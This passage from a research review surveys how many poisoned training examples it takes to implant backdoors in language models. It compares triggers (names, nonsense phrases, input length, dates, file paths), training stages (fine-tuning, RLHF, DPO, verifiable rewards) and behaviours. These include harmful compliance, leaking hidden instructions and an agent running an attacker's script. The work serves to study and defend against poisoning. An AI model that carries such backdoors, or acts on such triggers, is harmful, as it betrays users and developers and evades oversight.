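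Adding clean data also adds training steps, so the researchers tested whether the extra steps caused the German answers. They trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned exchanges for as many steps as the mixture had taken, and it still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned exchanges and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4%. They also varied the share of poisoned exchanges while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate was zero with no poisoned exchanges, peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned. A second set of runs peaked at 46%, when 35% were poisoned.

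The effect isn't confined to subliminal learning. Three other experiments gave the same pattern:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Without added clean data | With added clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions answered with archaic bird names | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 10% at most | 72% (Qwen3-8B), 77% (Gemma-3-4b-it) |
| Answers that game a grading rule, under a prompt asking for this | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
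| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird experiment adapts an earlier finding that such names can give a model a 19th-century persona. Its rates are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers, and a human check of a sample it had marked as positive found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The grading experiment always used 970 examples in total, so extra training can't explain the increase in harmful answers. However, the model already gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time before fine-tuning.

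Whether the backdoor takes hold depends on what the clean data contains. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of them reduced the rate of German answers from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. The clean examples most effective at implanting the backdoor matched the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the trait. When they removed the names from all examples, so that nothing distinguished the two kinds, the rate was zero in all nine settings they tested.

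Clean data also did not make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers. The rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500.

Near this minimum, adding clean data does weaken the backdoor. Two models trained on 500 poisoned lists reached at most 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues note that the rate fell once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, however, formed in pretraining even though only about one batch in 500 contained any poison, perhaps because a gibberish document shows the behaviour outright, whereas each list of numbers carries only a faint trace of it and the model has to accumulate these traces.

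### A small regression that reproduces the pattern

Clarke and colleagues explain that the poisoned data always pairs the task of continuing a number list with the name Michael, so training on that data alone doesn't determine which of the two becomes linked to German. If German becomes linked to the task, it won't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists contain the task without German, so adding them to the training data favors the link to the name.

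To put this in numbers, let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples. Let t be the part that the model attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model chooses t and g to make this sum as small as possible:

n_p × (θ − t − g)² + q × n_c × t² + a × t² + c × g²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to θ. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but should not show the trait. The factor q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model, as in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that keeps coefficients small. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task is a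 prominent feature of the prompt, so attaching the trait to it takes only a slight change in the parameters, while attaching it to a name takes a larger one.

The second and third terms both multiply t², so they combine into (a + q × n_c) × t². In other words, clean examples act as an additional penalty on attributing the trait to the task. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

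(a + q × n_c) × t = c × g

so the model divides the trait between the two explanations in inverse proportion to their penalties. Solving for g and dividing by θ yields L, the fraction of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, q = 1 and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. The table shows two steps in between.

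| Clean examples | Fraction attributed to the task | Fraction attributed to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data one adds. That limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.06 for 100, which accounts for the minimum poison count. The limit also gives one possible reason why the count should matter more than the share in general. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, L no longer depends on n_c, only on n_p.

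The same equations apply to ordinary backdoors, where the prompts at test time resemble those in training. A triggered prompt contains both features and brings out t + g, while an untriggered one brings out only t. With the constants above and no clean data, the trait appears at 0.99 of its full strength with the trigger and 0.96 without it. With 100,000 clean examples, it appears at 0.77 with the trigger and 0.01 without it. So the model at first shows the behaviour with or without the trigger, and clean data confines it to triggered prompts, much as in SilentCall.

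Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which tends to make models give harmful answers on other subjects too. With 1,500 examples, no trigger and no clean data, the model gave harmful answers 19 to 25% of the time. In other runs, they added a meaningless made-up tag to 6,000 such examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions without the tag. The rate was then 39 to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. In this case, general instructions were enough to mostly confine the harmful answers to prompts with the tag, presumably because they resemble the test questions.

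The researchers also looked for evidence of the two explanations inside the network. An instruction to speak German shifts the model's internal activity by 736 units in a particular direction, and they measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it in that same direction. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, both too small to affect the answers. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 on prompts with Michael, while on prompts with other names the activity moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

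Still, the regression is a sketch. Nobody measured a and c, and several results contradict it or lie outside it:

- According to the formula, L stays near 0.03 without clean data, no matter how much poison there is. But Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time.
- More examples of both kinds should always raise L. In an experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers, the rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, and only 26% with 150,000 of each.
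- The formula has no batches in it, so it can't produce the decline once poisoned examples become rarer than one per batch.
- Gemma never learned the German backdoor under plain gradient descent, as opposed to AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

### Why poisoning human preferences costs more

In the attacks described so far, the attacker writes the answers that the model learns to imitate, but developers also train chat models on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Then the chat model generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

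Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a trigger, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. To simulate this, they altered part of an existing set of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

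The reward model was easier to corrupt than the chat model. An unpoisoned reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs. One trained with 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the total, did so in only 42.5% of pairs that contained the trigger. The chat model gave harmful answers after the trigger only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned, and the effect was stronger at 10%.

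Rando and Tramèr point to how little control the attacker has over the last stage. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, every poisoned example directly raises the probability of the attacker's answer. In RLHF the attacker supplies the prompt but the model writes the answer. A model that nearly always refuses will rarely produce a harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to reward. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to stumble on one. The training objective also holds the model back, since it has roughly the form

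reward for the answer − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the model's earlier behaviour. As a further possible reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF has to cope with annotators who often disagree, so it may also tolerate a few malicious ones.

The researchers never changed the amount of clean data, so most of their results don't show whether the 5% figure reflects the share of poisoned examples or their number. One comparison suggests that the share matters. Two passes of the reinforcement stage over data with 3% poison exposed the model to about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, repeating a prompt may be less useful than adding a new one. A narrower backdoor, which worked mainly for requests about murder, succeeded at 3%.

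Supervised fine-tuning did not always require less poisoned data, either. When Rando and Tramèr trained a model by imitation alone on the same data, even 10% poison did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests. Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor did work on new requests, with far fewer poisoned examples. This may be because their compliant answers had passed an automatic check for actually complying, whereas Rando and Tramèr used whatever answers the existing comparisons contained.

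Later work on preference data also mostly reports the poisoned share of the data. *GREAT* (2025) cites a range of 1 to 5% for earlier attacks. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites the PoisonBench benchmark, in which the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the poisoned share. Neither summary shows whether a fixed number of poisoned comparisons would keep working as more clean ones are added.

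The attack remains difficult without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on comparisons, widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they produced such answers to new prompts much less reliably. The suggested explanation is that DPO rewards only the relative preference, so a model can satisfy it by making the rejected answer less likely while the attacker's answer remains too improbable to be generated. By contrast, a supervised backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) exceeded 90% attack success with only 2% of the examples poisoned.

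### Two hundred prompts when a rule gives the reward

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The rule might check whether a mathematical solution is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, implanted a backdoor through this kind of training by adding poisoned prompts, without changing the rule. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

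The experiments used 200 poisoned prompts with training sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions. Across five models, the attack success rate was between 60% and 76%, compared with 9% to 25% before training. Changing the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts constant had little effect on the success rate. This is the clearest sign so far that attack success in reinforcement learning can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as it does in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. However, the data sets are small, and the poisoned prompts still make up about 2% of them.

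Guo and colleagues also compared the training methods at 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples. RLHF gave the weakest backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning needed the fewest poisoned examples. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 50 achieved 67% success, about the same as 200 prompts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (69%). But on harmful tasks unlike those in training, such as misusing tools or writing malicious code, 200 supervised examples achieved 39% and 200 prompts with verifiable rewards achieved 82%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to supervised training memorising particular answers, while reinforcement learning amplifies a range of harmful answers that the model could already give.

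The attack did as well as it did with 200 prompts partly because the researchers selected the most promising ones from a larger pool. Without that selection, success on one test fell from 59% to 43%. Their trigger was also a long passage of instructions with worked examples, which is far from arbitrary, so the experiment doesn't show how many prompts a short, meaningless string would need under this kind of training.

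## Does the cost depend on the trigger?

The number of poisoned examples needed probably doesn't depend much on the trigger, at least in fine-tuning. Researchers have implanted backdoors with triggers as different as a nonsense phrase, a common first name and the length of the input, and most needed about 50 to 1,000 poisoned examples. But nearly every experiment changes the behaviour, the model or the training method along with the trigger, so a twofold or threefold difference could easily go unnoticed. The kind of trigger has a clearer effect on how precisely the model learns it.

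### How arbitrary were the triggers?

"Michael" and "brindle ovo taspin" are equally arbitrary triggers for German, but the name appears many thousands of times in any language model's pretraining data, while the nonsense phrase is new to the model. The phrase is therefore a harder test of the costly-target claim. The table sorts the triggers researchers have tried by what the model must detect.

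| Kind of trigger | Example | What the model must detect | Did it plausibly have this feature already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A made-up tag, or ten unusual punctuation marks in a row | Particular tokens next to each other | The tokens, but hardly the combination |
| Invented words | Three Latin-looking words | Word pieces in the right order | Only the pieces |
| Common name or word | "Michael" | A familiar word | Yes |
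| Input length | 90 tokens or more | How far the text stretches | Yes, roughly |
| Date or news event | A stated year, or a headline from after the model's training | A number in a known place, or an event it has not read about | The year, yes; the unknown event, perhaps |
| File path | Any path containing a certain company's name | A familiar name inside a path | Yes |

### Invented words and rare strings

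A model has to learn a detector for an invented phrase from scratch. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for that detector in Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger, three Latin words (nine tokens), makes the model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, which stops the switch. Then they restored the model's original internal activity one place at a time and measured how much of the switch came back.

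The detector is spread across four early layers of the model's 32. It consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The ten most important heads together restored 20 to 25% of the effect, and no single head restored more than about 3%.

The trigger the model learned is also less strict than the phrase its developers chose. The backdoor worked 98.9% of the time with the words in the right order, about 96% of the time in four of the five wrong orders, and 70% of the time with the order fully reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the attention heads contributed almost nothing. So the model seems to have learned three new words and to check that all three are present, with little regard for their order.

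*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real trigger phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. All three models distinguished the real phrase from the fakes between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Neither study measured how many examples a model needs to learn to recognise a trigger, but recognising a new phrase appears to occupy only a small part of the network.

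Unfamiliar triggers may even be easier to implant. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe computer code in plain language, and found that triggers made of rarer tokens succeeded more often and caused fewer false alarms. Triggers with tokens absent from the training data almost never went off by accident. As few as 20 poisoned examples among 454,000 could introduce a backdoor. The suggested reason is that these models memorise rare tokens better.

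*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for backdoors created by editing a model's parameters directly. The word "here" made a poor trigger because the behaviour also appeared on many prompts without it. A long phrase of unusual words rarely misfired but tended to work less often. This method uses no poisoned examples, so the results are little evidence of how many a trigger would need.

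### Familiar names and words

Word order matters much more when the trigger is a famous name than when it is a set of Latin words with no usual order. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained to react to "James Bond" reacted far less often to "Bond James". They still reacted to some extent when "Jim" replaced "James" or "Bind" replaced "Bond". Perhaps the models had already learned to represent the name as a unit during pretraining, and the backdoor used that representation, which depends on word order and is similar for close variants of the name.

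A model can learn not to react to inputs that resemble the trigger if the clean data contains them. When Clarke and colleagues included other first names in the clean examples, their models reacted only to Michael. One model learned five such backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, used the word "dormant" as a trigger that had to appear in the model's own previous answer. The word is ordinary but uncommon, occurring in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three public collections of chats, compared with over 93% for "the". The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on 1,000 conversations each. In 50 of these, the model's first answer contained "dormant" and its second complied with a harmful request. In matching conversations, the first answer did not contain the word and the model then refused.

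After this training on fifty examples, the models complied with 84 to 100% of harmful requests if the familiar word "dormant" had appeared in their first answer. When they had answered similar opening questions without using the word, they refused 83 to 100% of the time. The main control tests vary whether the word is present but not who wrote it, so the models may have learned to react to "dormant" anywhere in the conversation.

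### Input length

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a piece of text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) made models react to the number of tokens in the input. The main task was sorting news articles by topic. The poisoned examples were ordinary articles of the chosen length with the label changed to "World", so their wording didn't reveal the poisoning. The paper tested three rules, which triggered the backdoor at a minimum length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. With 300 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, every rule worked more than 96% of the time in each of four models.

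With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.4% (±8.5). This figure slightly flatters the backdoor, because an unpoisoned model also gives the label "World" to about 25% of these articles. Correcting for that gives

(91.4 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 0.89

so the backdoor changed about 89% of the answers that it could have changed. That is still a high rate for so few examples, and it resembles the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 needed to learn a nonsense phrase.

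A language model already represents the length of its input, because it needs each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the classifier scored well in the early layers of both a poisoned and an unpoisoned model. Its score fell to 0.90 by the last layers of the unpoisoned model but stayed at 1.0 in every layer of the poisoned one. So fine-tuning seems to have preserved an existing signal and connected it to the label.

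The researchers also changed the apparent length of articles without editing the text, by altering the numbers that mark each token's position. The articles had 30 to 60 tokens, too few to trigger a backdoor that activates at 90. When they added 80 to every number, the model still gave the label "World" 24% of the time. Doubling every number, which doubles the distances between tokens, raised this to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The model therefore responds to how far apart the tokens are.

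A trigger based on input length is easy to implant but imprecise. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. It revealed them 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, and 100% only at 67. Its internal representation of position changes gradually from one token to the next, so the model has trouble distinguishing neighbouring lengths.

Another disadvantage of ordinary cues for an attacker is that they also occur in clean data. Adding 100 correctly labelled articles of exactly the trigger length reduced the exact-length trigger's success rate from 97% to 78%. The "at least" rule was less affected, with a success rate of 95%. A nonsense phrase avoids this problem because nobody writes it by accident.

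### Dates and news events

A familiar trigger can still need many poisoned examples. A stated year is also easy for a model to detect, and Hubinger and others used one in their 2024 sleeper-agent models. Yet the date trigger in *SilentCall* took about 1,000 poisoned examples, roughly ten times as many as the length trigger. The behaviour may well explain the difference, since adding an extra command to an agent's work is harder than changing a one-word label.

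Recognising recent news is harder for a model. As SilentCall notes, Price and others (2024) tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. No list of words defines this trigger, so the model has to detect that an event is missing from its training text or use indirect clues, such as a familiar politician in a new office. The backdoor would not activate in any test that uses only older text.

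*ContextBench* (2025) later used the idea as a test case. It includes a backdoor that responds to *New York Times* headlines published after July 2023, and the task is to find text that triggers it. Another language model grades each attempt, giving credit both for mentioning recent events and for sounding like a headline. These cues are separate, so a model could learn the style of headlines without learning anything about dates. Ruling this out would require showing that the backdoor does not activate on older headlines.

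### File paths against rare strings

Hu and colleagues found the largest difference between two triggers in the same study. Their agent backdoor, which downloads and runs an attacker's script, hardly worked with a few thousand poisoned documents. In their main experiments they used about 500,000, or about 100 million tokens, which is 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens on which they trained each Qwen3 model.

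The later clean training consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe answers, preference training on 9,369 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks with automatic checks. For the company-name path and the row of rare punctuation marks, the table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. Each figure is an average of three runs, and those for the finished agent include the range in brackets.

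| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 600 million | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string | 600 million | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) |
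| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |

According to Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate is mostly low right after pretraining because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, and the backdoor starts to work. The two later stages change little.

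Success with the file path rises with model size, as it does with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through the later training. Each size had only three runs, and results for neighbouring sizes often overlap, but with the file path the worst 4-billion-parameter run beat every run of the smaller models.

The backdoor looks stronger over 32 attempts than in a single one. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the path and 1.8% when it was the rare string. The attack also needs its large dose of poisoned documents. With the rare string, one 4-billion-parameter run at the full dose reached 20.0% over 32 attempts, compared with 1.4% in the only run with 2,500 documents, where the rate without the trigger was 0%.

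All these results come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command. These did much worse, and the kind of document made a bigger difference than the kind of trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success fell from 92.7% to 3.2% with the path, and from 10.5% to practically zero with the rare string.

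Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns a way of responding from transcripts, which later clean chats overwrite, but learns something like a fact from statements, which clean chats never contradict. That's plausible, but the two sets of documents also differ in other ways. The transcripts came in 32 chat formats, none of which matched the finished agent's format, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. They also covered 20 writing styles instead of 50.

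### Are natural triggers cheaper?

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% doesn't prove that a model learns a natural trigger more easily than a strange one, because the test prompts also differed. The prompts with a path were requests to set something up, and one of them asked the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is close to what such a user wants. The prompts for the rare string were unrelated tasks such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. On those prompts, the model has to produce the attacker's command instead of a quite different correct answer.

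The path was also part of the request itself, while the rare string sat in a snippet pasted after the request, such as a chat message or a piece of a log. Moving the string to a random place within the task made little difference (12.5% instead of 10.5%), so its exact position is probably not the main problem. But in both cases the string was irrelevant to the task, whereas the user had asked the agent to work with the path.

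A rough calculation suggests that success depends heavily on the prompt. If every prompt with the rare string had the same small chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts should succeed at least once on roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes cluster on a minority of prompts, where about one attempt in six works. One would expect this if the backdoor depended on how well the command suits the task, but Hu and colleagues did not analyse which prompts succeeded.

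They also don't describe a test with set-up requests that contain some other path, so nobody can tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much would appear with any set-up request. The poison is certainly responsible, because the poisoned models never ran the command on a standard set of clean shell tasks and unpoisoned models never ran it at all. The backdoor worked about equally well on paths that were in the poisoned documents and on new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after fine-tuning). This rules out memorised paths, but a model that reacted to set-up requests in general would score the same.

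There is also no sign that the path needs fewer documents than the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the path's success rate was 0.0% in both the 600-million-parameter and 1.7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.1% for the rare string in the smaller model. Hu and colleagues did not test the path at any dose between 2,500 documents and the full dose, so the number it requires is unknown. Isolating the effect of naturalness would require putting both triggers into both kinds of request and varying the dose.

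### Triggers with two parts

Some triggers require a combination of cues. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models to recognise emotions in short messages, and to answer "joy" whenever one common word appeared in the instruction and another in the message. They reported that larger models needed more poison, with 3% of the data for 7 billion parameters, 5% for 13 billion and 10% for 30 billion. This increase contradicts both the flat results of Souly and colleagues and the trend in Hu and colleagues' models, though the full attack success rates look less orderly.

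| Poison share | Poisoned examples (of 16,000) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 480 | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 800 | 98.3% | 99.97% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% | 2,400 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. The largest reached 96.5% at a rate of 3%, and the claim that it needs 10% rests on a single dip at 5%. Huang and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times but do not mention repeating the training, and SilentCall's runs show that training with different seeds can produce very different results. Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs more data because it has more parameters to adjust. This doesn't fit their method well, because QLoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.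 The size trend is therefore more likely to be noise than an effect of the trigger's logic.

Within a single model, a trigger that combines two words does seem to need more poisoned examples than a one-word trigger. To teach the combination, Huang and colleagues added five counterexamples for every poisoned example. In these, only one of the words appeared or both appeared in the wrong places, and the answer was correct. Without the counterexamples, 160 poisoned examples gave the 7-billion-parameter model an attack success rate of 99.9%, but it also answered "joy" to 99.7% of the messages that contained only the second word, so it had learned a one-word trigger. With the counterexamples, 160 poisoned examples achieved 28.1%, and it took 480 to reach 100%. In the four other models of similar size that they tested, 160 poisoned examples gave between 89 and 100% success with a one-word trigger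 and between 53 and 82% with the combination.

Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they combined a short nonsense string with a minimum input length. The model began to react to the string even in inputs that were too short. It learned to respond only when both conditions were met after the researchers gave it extra clean examples just below the required length.

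## Does the cost depend on the behaviour?

The amount of poisoned data needed probably depends on the behaviour, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The chat-model backdoors that took fewer than 100 poisoned examples triggered things the models could already do, such as writing German or answering requests they normally refuse. Backdoors that had to add a specific new command took about a thousand examples, or hundreds of thousands of documents when the poison went into pretraining. However, the command experiments also used different models, training methods and tests, which could explain some of the difference. One study also taught models strings of random tokens with about as much poisoned data as it takes to make a model produce gibberish.

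### Four behaviours at the same dose

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared four behaviours, including the gibberish that Souly and colleagues later adopted. For each behaviour, they trained separate models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned text imitating chats between a user and an assistant made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then turned every model into a chatbot with clean fine-tuning and preference training, and tested how much of the poison's effect remained.

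Three of the four behaviours survived. The models trained to produce gibberish did so in up to 100% of their answers when the prompt contained the trigger. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal confidential instructions. In the larger models, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written request did in unpoisoned models. The third attack, which isn't a backdoor because it had no trigger, trained the models to favour one product over another or to favour false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. On questions held back from training, the poisoned models shifted towards the attacker's answer. The test was lenient, though, because it counted a success whenever the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, even if it would have written neither.

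The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests, did not survive clean training, after which poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones. One explanation is that the clean training included examples of safe answers, which directly oppose this behaviour, but nothing that opposed gibberish after a trigger. The trigger still often made the models produce rambling, incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full data set, weren't capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. Souly and colleagues' Llama model, which was far better trained, learned to comply with harmful requests from a few dozen examples.

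The figure of 0.1% is little help in comparing how much poisoned data the four behaviours need, because the researchers looked for a minimum only for gibberish. The gibberish attack clearly worked at shares of 0.001% and above, and the next lower share they tried was 0.0001%. The threshold therefore lies somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. This agrees well with Souly and colleagues' results, in which about 168,000 poisoned tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. Repeating a prompt might need just as little poisoned data, or a hundred times more.

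### Harmful answers from the word "Sure"

An attacker can train a chat model to give harmful answers without including any in the training data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger, such as "xylophone", to harmful requests that a model refused, and paired each with only the answer "Sure". They included an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and added ordinary instructions to bring the data set to between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

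The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 100 new harmful requests that the original models had refused. With 20 to 50 poisoned examples, the share of triggered answers beginning with "Sure" rose to nearly 100%. With more than about 50 examples, the models also went on to give harmful content 60 to 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model did so less than 15% of the time. Neither the size of the data set nor the choice of trigger word made much difference.

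A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer that begins with "Sure" is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P("Sure" given the request and trigger) × P(harmful continuation given the request, trigger and "Sure")

The poisoned examples contain nothing that could teach the model the harmful continuation, so the knowledge in the harmful answers must have come from earlier training. The poison only removed the refusal that normally prevented those answers. As an invented example, suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" for one harmful request in a thousand, and then continues with harmful content 70% of the time. It gives harmful answers to only 0.07% of these requests. If training makes it always begin with "Sure" and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 70%. Tan and colleagues observed that models continued with harmful content 60% to 80%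 of the time after "Sure".

GPT-3.5, by contrast, almost always answered "Sure" and then stopped once it was trained on more than about 50 poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which may have separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. GPT-3.5 may also have learned the examples more exactly, since every poisoned answer ends after "Sure". If so, the Llama models complied because they learned the examples less completely.

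The researchers then removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The models needed about 150 poisoned examples to answer "Sure" reliably. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and 5% without it. So agreement learned on harmless requests carries over to harmful ones, but only weakly.

Including complete harmful answers doesn't seem to greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples the attack needs. Souly and colleagues included them, and their fitted formula gives 80% success at about 30 examples. Tan and colleagues left them out and reached 60 to 80% at around 50. The two studies used different test questions and automatic judges, so the difference may not be meaningful. If the model had been learning how to write harmful answers from the poisoned examples, leaving those answers out should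 have raised the number needed by much more.

### Personas from bird names

Poisoned examples can also make a model adopt a persona that they don't demonstrate. Clarke and colleagues describe two such experiments, published in 2025 by Betley and others. In one, a model trained on 90 poisoned examples and 3,000 benign ones, which it had written itself, took on a persona only when the trigger was present. When the model trained on the 90 poisoned examples alone, it took on the persona with or without the trigger. So the 90 examples were enough to produce the persona, and adding the benign ones made it depend on the trigger.

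In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. A list of bird names contains no information about how people of that time wrote about medicine or travel, so the model must have learned this before the fine-tuning. The names probably served as evidence of what sort of text it was supposed to write.

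The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke and colleagues strengthened it by mixing in modern bird names. The number of poisoned examples mattered here too. Gemma-3-4b-it used the persona in 77% of its answers to Michael when trained on 600 old names, but in 7.7% when trained on 100, with the data set kept the same size.

The number of poisoned examples needed may depend more on how they convey a behaviour than on the behaviour itself. GPT-3.5 learned to switch into German after training on 50 to 90 German answers, while Qwen3-8B needed 1,500 number lists to do so 70% of the time. The models differ, but the second count is roughly 17 to 30 times higher for the same behaviour, so no single count applies to "writing German".

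### Are random tokens an unnatural target?

Souly and colleagues describe random tokens as a collapse of the model's output distribution, though such gibberish looks like the clearest example of a behaviour that no model would have before poisoning. They describe the switch to German as a targeted shift of the distribution, and tested it partly to find out whether their results would hold for a behaviour with a definite aim.

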